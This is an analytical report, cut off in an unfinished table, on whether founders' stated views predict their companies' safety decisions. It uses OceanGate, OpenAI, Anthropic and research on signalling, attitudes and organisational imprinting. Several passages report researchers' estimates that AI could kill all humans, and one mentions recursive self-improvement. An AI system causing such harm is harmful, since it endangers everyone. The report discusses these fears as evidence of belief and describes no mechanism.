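# Do founders' stated worldviews predict the safety decisions of technology companies?

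## What the question means and what would count as an answer

Founders of technology companies often say publicly how dangerous they think their technology is and how a company should handle the danger. Investors, regulators and job applicants use these statements to predict what the company will do when safety takes extra money or time. How well the statements predict those decisions is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from research in management, psychology and statistics, along with the records of particular companies.

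Stockton Rush, co-founder of the submersible company OceanGate, complained in interviews that regulation was holding the industry back. In June 2023 the company's vessel Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic, killing Rush and the four others aboard. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators found Rush had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations. Rush's conduct seems to match his stated views, but Sam Altman's seems not to. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he co-founded OpenAI, which went on to build and sell some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

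Neither case settles the question. Rush is one founder, and nobody has counted the founders who complain about regulators but run careful companies. The investigators also blamed weak rules for novel submersibles and an ineffective process for protecting whistleblowers (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). Those gaps would have allowed recklessness whatever the founder believed. In Altman's case, the mismatch depends on which of his statements one picks. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quotes a June 2015 interview in which Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". A prediction based on that remark would have been that Altman would build such a company.

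### Founders, worldviews and safety decisions

In this report, a founder is someone who took part in setting up a company and helped decide what it was for, whom it hired and where its money came from. Influence over these early choices matters more for prediction than the title of founder, which is a poor guide on its own. Tesla's early press releases named two founders, Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning, but after Eberhard and Elon Musk settled a lawsuit, a spokesperson named five, according to Greentech Media's *As Tesla Settles Lawsuit, Five Founders Emerge*. NBC Bay Area's *Tesla CEO Settles for "Founder" Title* describes Eberhard and Tarpenning as the actual founders and says the settlement let Musk and two other executives use the word.

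Co-founders who leave are still founders, but their statements become less useful for predicting the company's decisions over time. In February 2026, Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that six of the twelve founding members had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. By late March, the remaining five co-founders other than Musk had reportedly left too, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Those eleven people's beliefs about risk can now affect xAI's decisions only through the rules, habits and colleagues they left behind.

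Chief executives who did not found their companies, such as Sundar Pichai at Google, belong in a separate comparison group. If their statements predict safety decisions as well as founders' statements do, then the statements are predictive because the speaker runs the company, and having founded it adds nothing.

A founder's *stated worldview* is what he or she has published or said on record about how dangerous a technology is, what matters, and how the company should act. Altman's post is nearly all about the danger. Someone who believes a technology is dangerous might refuse to build it, lobby for laws against it, or try to build it before someone less careful does, so the belief alone is not enough to predict what a founder will do. Private emails and diaries don't count as stated worldviews because outsiders could not have used them to make predictions at the time, but they can help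 show whether a founder meant what he or she said.

A *safety decision* is a company's choice about which risks to accept, when and how to release a product, or how much to spend on preventing harm. A company may be cautious in one of these choices and not in another, for example by paying for a large safety team but still releasing early. A safety decision is also distinct from its outcome. During Titan's 2022 expedition, the monitoring system recorded data that Coast Guard investigators concluded OceanGate should have analysed and acted on. OceanGate did nothing about the data, carried out no preventative maintenance and stored the vessel improperly before the 2023 season. These would have been the same safety decisions if the hull had lasted another year.

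### Predicting, causing and explaining afterwards

People who say that a founder's worldview "explains" a company's conduct may be making any of three claims. The predictive claim is that knowing the founder's stated worldview in advance would help someone forecast the company's decision. The causal claim is that the company would have decided differently if the founder had believed something else. The hindsight claim is only that the founder's belief makes sense of the decision after it is known.

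A founder's stated worldview can predict safety decisions even if the belief behind it doesn't influence them. Suppose the founders who write about danger mostly work in fields like medicine, where regulators force everyone to be cautious. Their essays would then predict cautious decisions, but regulation would be the cause. Conversely, sincere worry about safety might change what founders do, but if every founder in the industry, worried or not, publishes much the same paragraph about responsibility, an outsider couldn't use it to tell which founders are worried.

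The statistician Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces the difference to a gap between the thing a theory is about and the thing a researcher can measure. Here the theory is about belief, and the measurement is a published sentence. Shmueli uses a standard breakdown of the error a model makes on a new case:

expected prediction error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Prediction error combines noise, bias and estimation variance. Noise is the variation that would remain even with the correct model, bias comes from having the wrong theory, and estimation variance comes from fitting a theory to a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain try to reduce bias. Forecasters try to reduce the total error, so they will accept a cruder theory if it lowers the variance enough. A wrong model can therefore predict better than the right one, especially when data are scarce.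 There are only a handful of frontier AI developers (companies training models at or near the most capable level of the day), so a subtle and largely correct account of a founder's mind could still predict less accurately than a crude rule of thumb.

Researchers often make predictive claims without testing them properly. Shmueli reports a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals. It found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those modelled or tested prediction properly. Published links between executives' beliefs and company behaviour are usually associations within data the researchers already had.

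The hindsight claim is by far the easiest of the three to satisfy. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, point out that people can make sense afterwards of events that nobody could have predicted. Altman's post, for example, could explain either a decision to stay out of AI or the decision to enter it, since a frightened person might avoid the field or might want careful people to get there first. The post therefore would not have predicted which Altman chose.

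An investor or regulator who wants to know what a company will do next only needs to know whether the founder's stated worldview predicts its safety decisions. A board that is considering replacing the founder with someone more worried about safety needs to know whether the founder's beliefs cause those decisions, because it is assuming that a different belief would produce different ones.

### Doing better than the base rate

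To count as predictive, founders' stated worldviews should improve on a baseline forecast. The natural baseline is the base rate, which is how often the decision occurs across all comparable companies, regardless of founder. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited location 70% of the time. A forecaster who predicts people's locations with 70% accuracy therefore does no better than someone who always guesses their most-visited location.

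The same test works for founders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 firms each find a serious fault shortly before a product launch. Twenty have founders who have written about the importance of safety, and the other 20 do not. Delaying the launch counts as the cautious decision, and 16 of the 40 firms delay, so the base rate is 40%. Someone who knows only that figure should guess "no delay" every time, and will be right about 24 firms. A second forecaster ignores the base rate and uses only what the founders have written, guessing "delay" for the firms whose founders wrote about safety and "no delay" for the rest.

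| Invented case | Delays among 20 firms with safety-minded founders | Delays among the other 20 firms | Correct guesses from founders' words | Correct guesses from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless predictor | 8 | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Weak predictor | 10 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Useful predictor | 13 | 3 | 30 | 24 |

When the predictor is useless, firms in both halves delay equally often, and the forecaster who uses founders' stated worldviews does worse than the one who ignores them. The useful predictor raises the score from 24 to 30.

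The weak predictor is the harder case to interpret and perhaps the realistic one. Half of the firms with safety-minded founders delay, compared with 30% of the others, but knowing the founders' stated views does not increase the number of correct guesses. Those views are still somewhat informative, because a regulator with few inspectors would sensibly send its inspectors first to the firms that are less likely to delay. The gap might also be due to chance. If 16 delays fell at random among the 40 firms, a gap at least this wide between the halves would occur about one time in three, compared with about three times in a thousand for the gap in the useful case.

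In real cases, somebody has to decide what counts as "safety-minded" and "cautious". Hofman and colleagues show how much such choices matter. They used one month of Twitter posts and a single forecasting model, and varied only which posts to include and how to score the forecasts. One defensible set of choices made the predictions look extremely accurate, and another left 60% of the variation unexplained. A researcher who settles the definitions after seeing what the companies did can get nearly any answer. Chance also limits what anyone could predict. If release decisions depend mainly on chance events, such as a rival's surprise launch, even perfect knowledge of the founder would help only a little.

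### Two traps in the evidence

Nobody has a clean sample of 40 firms, only cases that are famous because of how they ended. OceanGate became widely known when Titan imploded. A submersible company whose founder scoffed at the rules but retired without an accident would have attracted no public inquiry and few reporters.

The invented firms show how badly this can mislead. Even when the predictor is useless, 20 of the 40 firms fit the founder's words: eight with safety-minded founders that delayed, and twelve with other founders that did not. The remaining 20 contradict them. A journalist could therefore collect many true stories of founders whose words foretold their conduct, or just as many of founders who acted against their words.

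Readers do not correct for this, even when they know about it. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked people to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar company. Some participants first saw five successful companies, each with a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same five companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out. All 1,317 people in the analysis had passed checks that they understood how the experimenters had picked the examples, and a correct bet could earn them a dollar. Among those who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. The experiment concerned business success, not safety, but a reader who reasons from Rush to founders in general is also generalizing from selected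 examples, in this case only one.

Jerker Denrell argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that the organizations we can observe are the survivors of a process that has already removed many others. A sample of AI founders would therefore miss people who started no company because they thought the technology too dangerous to build, and cautious founders who ran out of money. Denrell also told Krakovsky (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. Anyone who classifies a founder's attitude to risk after an accident is open to the same bias.

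Founders also revise their accounts. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, followed 198 Americans who tried to start a business and gave up. While still trying, they gave the business an average 77.3% chance of operating in five years. After quitting, they recalled having given it a 58.8% chance of ever becoming an operating business. The first outcome is harder to achieve than the second, so the difference in wording should have narrowed the gap. A founder accused of abandoning a principle usually has more reason to revise their account than these people, who had no lawsuit to win or reputation to protect.

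Memory of company strategy seems to be no better. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategy, and two years later asked them what it had been. In 58% of cases the later account disagreed with the earlier one. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined that study and found the problem less serious. They argued that researchers can use recollections if the questions measure reliably. This is a fair defence of well-designed questionnaires, but it gives little support for relying on a founder's memoir or a podcast interview.

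Records written before anyone knew how things would end are better evidence than any later testimony. Some came out in the lawsuit over OpenAI's origins. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, for allegedly abandoning its founding mission, which they denied. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the substance (Michigan Public, 2026). But the trial did bring out emails, texts and diary entries, according to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The same goes for public statements. Altman's 2015 posts are fair evidence because they came before OpenAI existed, as the reprint *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* notes.

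### From a sentence to a decision

Even a dated statement affects what a company does only indirectly, through a chain of five links: statement, belief, founder's choice, organization and decision. The founder may not believe the statement, having written it to please investors or recruits. A founder who does believe it may still choose against it, or may find that it doesn't favor any particular choice. Managers, engineers and shareholders have their own aims and may resist or change what the founder chooses. Even if they accept it, the company may not act on it when a rival has just launched or money is running out.

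If each of the four steps between links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 40% of the time. (A company can still decide cautiously when the chain breaks, for reasons unrelated to the founder.) A poor record of prediction would therefore be equally consistent with founders who lie and with sincere founders who keep getting overruled. An outsider would want to respond differently to those two situations, but can tell them apart only with evidence about the separate steps.

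## From a published belief to a founder's choice

It is hard to infer what a founder believes from a public warning, because a warning is easy to make and often reaches people whose money, work or permission the founder needs.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still inform people when speaker and listener want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how the information shrinks as their interests diverge. In their standard example the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, which could stand for how dangerous a technology is. The listener wants to act on the true number, while the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were higher by an amount b. Listeners who know about this bias won't believe a precise figure.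 The speaker can credibly convey only which of N bands the number falls into, and N must satisfy

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 0.05, listeners can learn at most whether the danger is low, middling or high. At a bias of 0.25 or more, they learn nothing. The same limits apply to a founder who wants people to think the danger is smaller than it is.

A *costly signal* is an act or statement that would require a large sacrifice from someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as less able people find it harder to get.

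Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for caution is worth $50 million to a company because it makes hiring easier. Its founder can earn that reputation by signing a contract that lets outside inspectors block any launch. Signing costs a founder who fears the product only $20 million, because he would have delayed most of those launches anyway. It costs a founder who privately thinks the fear is overblown $80 million, so only the fearful founder signs. If the reputation becomes worth $100 million, both sign, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart. An essay about danger wouldn't help outsiders tell them apart in either case, because publishing it costs both founders about the same.

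Outsiders seldom know how much a founder loses by stating a belief, and the loss depends on who is listening. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the frontier AI developer Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. That gives any founder competing for the same researchers a reason to sound worried. Recruits can also check a founder's sincerity better than most people, since they soon see how the company works, and they can resign publicly if they feel misled.

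Companies describe risk differently to investors. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they file before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have reason to list everything. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what the founder fears. A founder speaking to regulators might exaggerate danger to win rules that burden smaller rivals, or play it down to avoid rules altogether.

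### Are AI founders' warnings marketing?

Many critics think AI companies call their products dangerous as a form of advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this charge. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that it lets companies look safety-minded while they neglect the harm they already cause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety".

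Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, though readers can assess the reasoning without trusting the institute. The finding doesn't show whether founders' warnings are sincere, because a founder might issue them in the hope of attracting money even if they don't attract any.

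Several of the people selling the most AI have played down fears about it, which counts against the theory that fear is used to sell AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for advanced AI, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. The narrower theory that warnings help one developer stand out from others is harder to dismiss, because a company like Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, would have no use for that advantage.

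Warnings from before a founder had a product, such as Altman's 2015 post, are better evidence of what the founder believed. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, years before Anthropic had a product. But *Concrete Problems* was about accidents with badly designed systems, such as a cleaning robot that breaks things, and said researchers could study these without invoking extreme scenarios. It is good evidence that Amodei took safety seriously early on, but not that he feared extinction. Founders with no product may also have people to win over. Within a year of his post, Altman was asking researchers and donors to join a new organization.

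The most direct testimony comes from employees. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His resignation thread said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express more fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for solving the problem, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

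Coxon gave up a job to say this, and Hubinger contradicted any impression that his employer had the danger under control, which makes both statements more credible. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but he accepts that the fear is widespread and reports that other researchers at both companies confirmed Coxon's account of what they believe.

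Founders do not necessarily share their employees' fears. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and opposes building superintelligence, draws this contrast in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under his username, So8res. He describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead insisted that Coxon hadn't mainly been criticizing Anthropic, which Coxon then denied. Someone using extinction to sell a product would presumably have said yes. The evasion fits Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears, but also fits a founder who is less afraid than his staff.

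The evidence suggests that founders who warn about AI do think it is dangerous. There is much weaker evidence about how dangerous they think it is, and a sincere warning may still be good for business.

### How well attitudes predict actions

Sincere people don't always act on their attitudes. Between 1930 and 1932, when prejudice against Chinese people was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the country with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. He later wrote to ask the same places whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, more than 90% said no. LaPiere (1934), in *Attitudes vs. Actions*, concluded that a questionnaire was a poor guide to how people treat a real customer.

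The comparison had flaws. The person who answered the letter might not have been the one at the front desk, and the couple were well dressed and had a white professor with them. The question in the letter also concerned a whole category of people, while the clerk was dealing with two pleasant travellers.

Later researchers mostly report a correlation, which is 0 if attitudes don't help predict behavior and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behavior that is associated with variation in attitude, so a correlation of 0.30 leaves 91% unaccounted for. *Attitudes Versus Actions* (Wicker, 1969) reviewed several dozen studies and found correlations that were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero.

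Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found a stronger link between attitudes and behavior. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) combined 128 sets of data, many from experiments on newly formed attitudes, and found an average correlation of about 0.5. For comparison, among the 40 invented firms that found a fault before a launch, the useful predictor has a correlation of 0.51 with delay, and the weak one has a correlation of 0.20.

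How specific the attitude is makes a large difference. Kraus examined eight studies that compared general attitudes with attitudes toward the exact behavior in question. The general ones had an average correlation with behavior of 0.13, and the exact ones 0.54. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude–Behavior Relation*, show the gradient within one group of women whose use of the contraceptive pill they tracked for two years:

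| Attitude the researchers asked about | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

"AI could be catastrophic" is a general statement, like the question about birth control, while "We will not release a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon" is closer to the specific question about the next two years. Founders' best-known statements are mostly general, so based on these figures they should predict very little about a particular release.

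Glasman and Albarracín also found that attitudes predict behavior better when people can recall them easily and hold them steadily. Direct experience and frequent repetition make an attitude easier to recall, and an AI founder who has worked on the technology for years and gives interviews about it every month has both. Attitudes were also more predictive when people had considered information on only one side. Founders look less predictable in this respect. Amodei, for example, writes that AI can bring about both great good and great ill, and anyone who believes this has reasons both to speed up and to slow down.

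These studies measured ordinary people, often students, making choices that usually required little sacrifice. Nobody has run a similar study on founders deciding whether to delay a product. The correlations may differ in size for founders, but specific attitudes probably still predict decisions better than general ones, because a general attitude is compatible with many different decisions.

### The case for building it oneself

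The argument for building a technology because one fears it runs as follows.

1. The technology is dangerous.
2. Someone will build it anyway.
3. Whoever leads its development shapes how it turns out.
4. We would be more careful than the others.
5. Having that influence requires staying at the frontier.

Together, the five premises imply that we should build the technology and try to stay near the front. Amodei defends a version of this strategy that he calls *race to the top*, which means staying at the frontier to raise safety standards across the industry. Someone who rejects any of the five premises can fear the technology as much as Amodei does and refuse to build it.

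Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. The usual reply is that when the stakes are this high, even a small chance matters. A more awkward objection is that the danger may be too great to justify building AI at all. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high to accept in the first nuclear test. Hubinger's figure for AI is more than a hundred times that. Amodei replies that the risk is not fixed, because careful builders can make it very small. If so, the argument for building depends heavily on how careful the builders are.

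The premise founders repeat most often is that someone will build powerful AI anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that people at the companies are frightened and would like something to defuse the race, but wrongly assume that nothing can. In his testimony (openparliament.ca), he points to the huge stocks of chips that frontier training needs, without which the race could not continue at anything like its present pace. A founder can fairly reply that only governments could enforce a limit on access to chips, and that if one company withdrew, its rivals would keep building. But each company that enters the race for this reason also strengthens the case for others to enter.

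A belief about rivals can also go out of date. Saunders writes that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to quit once Hitler was no longer likely to get the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, although many had also joined because they feared a German bomb.

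Amodei describes one way that leading the field could shape the outcome. He says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A leader could in principle slow down at the critical moment and use its lead for safety research, but CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. CA23 also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic therefore seems more likely to influence the outcome by example than by a well-timed pause.

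The claim to be more careful than others deserves suspicion because nearly everyone makes it. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, found that 88% of the American students surveyed placed themselves in the safer half of drivers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't taking safety seriously enough, but OpenAI's founders had also presented themselves as the careful ones. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's worst.

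Still, some company has to be the most careful, and whether that matters depends on how hard the safety problem is. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks good if the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods. If the problem is much harder, the outlook is grim whichever company leads. A founder's opinion of how hard the problem is may therefore be more informative than their opinion of the danger.

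Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent evaluator that tries to influence AI companies from outside rather than by competing at the frontier. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though he thinks the leader has more influence. CA23 also lists commercial success among the things that help a company influence policy. But if safety depends on keeping up, it is hard to know where to stop competing, because raising more money, releasing sooner and taking customers from rivals all count as work for safety.

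### License and duty

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they are the only ones sufficiently worried about superintelligence, and that they treat this belief as permission to compete aggressively and even to defy the government. One of his examples is Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken its Fable model when customers used it to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic, which soon changed the plan, said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Thompson concludes that the company doesn't think anyone else should be building such models.

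Thompson argues that sincerity makes a founder bolder. If he is right, an investor who verified that a founder's fear was genuine would be wrong to expect caution. His main evidence is that policies adopted for safety keep turning out to be good for business. But the same would be true if safety were a pretext, or if the policies served both ends. Only decisions in which safety and revenue conflict could distinguish between these explanations.

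Soares, starting from the same premises, says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". On this view, a founder who builds only because the race can't be stopped should also be working very hard to stop it.

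Amodei has done some work of this kind. On September 12, 2026, he called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Soares published his criticism two months after the September appeal and still judged that Anthropic was not acting on its leaders' worldview. Amodei still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

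The two men disagree less about the danger than about whether the race can be stopped and what a company owes the world if it joins in. Calling for everyone to slow down demands little of a founder, who can then carry on as before. Backing a binding law demands more, though less if the founder's company expects the law to hold back its rivals too. A promise to stop on stated terms if others do the same would be a better test of whether a founder regrets the race or merely uses it as an excuse.

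### Which beliefs separate the builders from the rest

Coxon, Benton, Krueger, Soares and Amodei all think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Coxon left the industry and urged other researchers to do the same, while Benton went to work for an evaluator. Krueger wants to restrict the supply of chips, Soares campaigns against building superintelligence, and Amodei runs one of the companies building the most capable models. Their shared belief is not enough to predict who would do what. Their views on whether rivals can be stopped, and on what good a careful company can do while leading the field, would have been much more useful.

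Five outspoken people are not a representative sample, and some of their beliefs may have followed their choices. A person who wants to build AI, for the money or the excitement, has a motive to believe that others would build it anyway. Krueger mentions the desire to make "tons of money" alongside the fear that somebody else will do it. Which came first matters little for forecasting, because a founder's stated view of rivals would accompany the decision to build either way. But if the belief followed the choice, persuading a founder that the race can be stopped may not change the founder's conduct.

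A founder who believes that rivals are reckless and that only companies at the frontier have influence will probably spend on safety as long as the company keeps its position, and will find it hard to hold back a product when a rival has just released one. That forecast is still about as general as asking people their opinion of birth control pills to predict whether they will take them. An outsider could make a more specific forecast only if the founder said in advance what would make the company stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but nobody outside the company can observe when that belief changes.

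## Imprinting: how founders' ideas become lasting features of a company

A founder can check most of the work of ten employees in person, but in a company of a thousand, people the founder has never met decide what to test and what to ship. The founder's views then affect those decisions only if they have shaped the company's habits, rules and hiring. One way this happens is what researchers call *imprinting*, in which an organization takes on features of its founders and surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them after conditions change.

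### What counts as an imprint

The idea goes back to *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), in which the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that industries kept features of the period in which they arose. Trades that existed before factories, such as farming and shopkeeping, still relied heavily on unpaid family members in the twentieth century, while younger industries employed more clerks and salaried professionals. Founders have to use the methods and workers available at the time. An organization may then keep its original form because it still works well, because people inside have an interest in keeping it, or because no competitor forces a change.

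*Imprinting*, by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik (2013), defines the idea in three parts. An organization is unusually open to influence for a brief period. During that period it comes to reflect features of its surroundings, which may include its founder. Those features then persist even when the surroundings change significantly. Under this definition, careful product testing is not an imprint if a company does it because a regulator still requires it. Marquis and Tilcsik also allow for more than one sensitive period, so later leaders can leave their own imprints, for example during a crisis or a merger.

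Early events also matter in *path dependence*, but because each step makes the next one in the same direction easier. A carmaker might choose a type of battery almost at random, then train its engineers to use it and sign long supply contracts, until switching would cost more than staying. Knowing the founder's beliefs wouldn't have helped anyone predict which type it would end up with. With an imprint, conditions during the sensitive period directly explain the lasting feature, so knowing the founder's ideas at the time should help predict it.

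A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between groups of organizations that started at different times. Imprinting can produce one, but so can other causes. For example, companies founded in a boom might look reckless for years simply because easy funding kept the weakest of them in business. A founder can also imprint a single company without making its whole generation different.

### How ideas spread through the Zeiss company

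*Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (Becker, 2025) uses company archives to follow the German optics firm Zeiss from 1846 to 1990. Carl Zeiss, who opened the business in Jena to make microscopes, wanted his workers to make every part with extreme precision. He also wanted to design lenses by calculation instead of trial and error, although nobody yet knew how. The first mathematician he asked died in 1854 without finding a method. In 1865 he approached Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the local university. Abbe joined the firm the next year and had worked out the theory by 1872. He later became co-owner and ran the company after Zeiss died in 1888.

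Becker identifies four ways in which Zeiss and Abbe turned these working principles into lasting features of the company. The first was their early decisions about jobs, hiring and products. Until the 1870s each worker had built a whole instrument. As the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350, the two men separated design from manufacturing and made calculation and technical drawing into specialist jobs. Abbe then gave these specialists their own offices, and later managers added more. There were two calculation offices by 1899, three in 1919 and five by 1943. The company hired 17 scientists between 1898 and 1902. Abbe chose new products more for their use of the firm's science than for their expected profit.

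The two men also taught their methods in person. Zeiss trained his apprentices himself, and his first employee, August Löber, then trained the firm's optical workers, directly or through others. Abbe questioned one recruit, Max Fischer, for two hours a day for two years about every piece of business he handled, and stopped abruptly once he was satisfied. Zeiss could be harsher. In about 1885 he inspected some microscope stands, had the worker carry them to an anvil and smashed them one after another with a hammer. This could teach employees more than a speech about quality, because an owner who cared mainly about sales would have repaired the stands or sold them anyway.

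Becker calls the third mechanism role modelling. Abbe did research, reorganized the workshops and handled commercial matters, and the managers who followed him tried to do the same. One of them, Rudolph Straubel, described his involvement in so many parts of the business as Abbe's spirit.

Finally, Abbe wrote rules that bound the company's managers by law. In 1891 he transferred the company to a foundation whose statutes ran to 122 paragraphs. At least one member of the management board had to be a scientific expert, and the company could enter only fields that kept technology closely linked to science. Demel's *In Good Company?* describes the foundation as Abbe's way of building his personal values into the firm's governance. Abbe had practised science-based design for about twenty years before he wrote the statutes, so many of the rules described what employees already did. Founders who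 publish principles before their company has any habits have a harder task.

During and after the Second World War, Zeiss lost its patent documents, its technical drawings and many of its employees. In 1945 the US Army moved 77 of the firm's most important staff out of Jena before Soviet forces took over, and those staff started a second Zeiss company in West Germany. East Germany nationalized the original firm in 1948 and suspended its statutes. Both companies nevertheless set up calculation, design and measurement offices again. Four decades after the split, they were still patenting in much the same areas of technology, with a correlation of 0.93.

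The law cannot explain why the eastern company kept to Abbe's plan after the state had suspended his statutes. Becker argues that employees felt obliged to follow the statutes. Some evidence for this comes from 1933, when managers formally protested against changes the Nazi administration had ordered to the foundation, even though a local party leader had threatened them with a concentration camp. But shared expertise probably accounts for part of the correlation, since two optics companies that inherited the same specialists would patent in similar areas even if nobody remembered Abbe. It is hard to know how much of the similarity to credit to him without the same figure for unrelated optics companies.

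Becker chose to study the company Zeiss because historians already knew that some of its features had lasted. The study can therefore show how imprinting works, but not how often founders succeed at it. Zeiss and Abbe also had unusually specific ideas and were unusually persistent about them. Abbe insisted on precision even when military customers would have preferred cheaper, more portable instruments.

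### When start-ups abandon the founder's model

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, begun in 1994, gives a better idea of how often founders' ideas last. Its researchers studied young Silicon Valley technology companies with at least ten employees, most of them no more than ten years old. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, report that 109 of the first 250 companies they wrote to agreed to take part. Companies that failed very early could not have entered the sample.

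Interviewers asked a founder of each company whether he or she had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start. They asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. A *blueprint*, in this sense, is a founder's early model of how the organization should hire, motivate and control people. The answers varied along three dimensions: what would attach employees to the company, what the company would look for when hiring, and how it would control their work. These choices allow 36 combinations, but just over half of the founders described one of only five. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, counted how many of those blueprints the chief executive still held when the researchers visited:

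| Blueprint | What attaches employees | What the company hires for | How it controls work | Founders | Still held by the chief executive |
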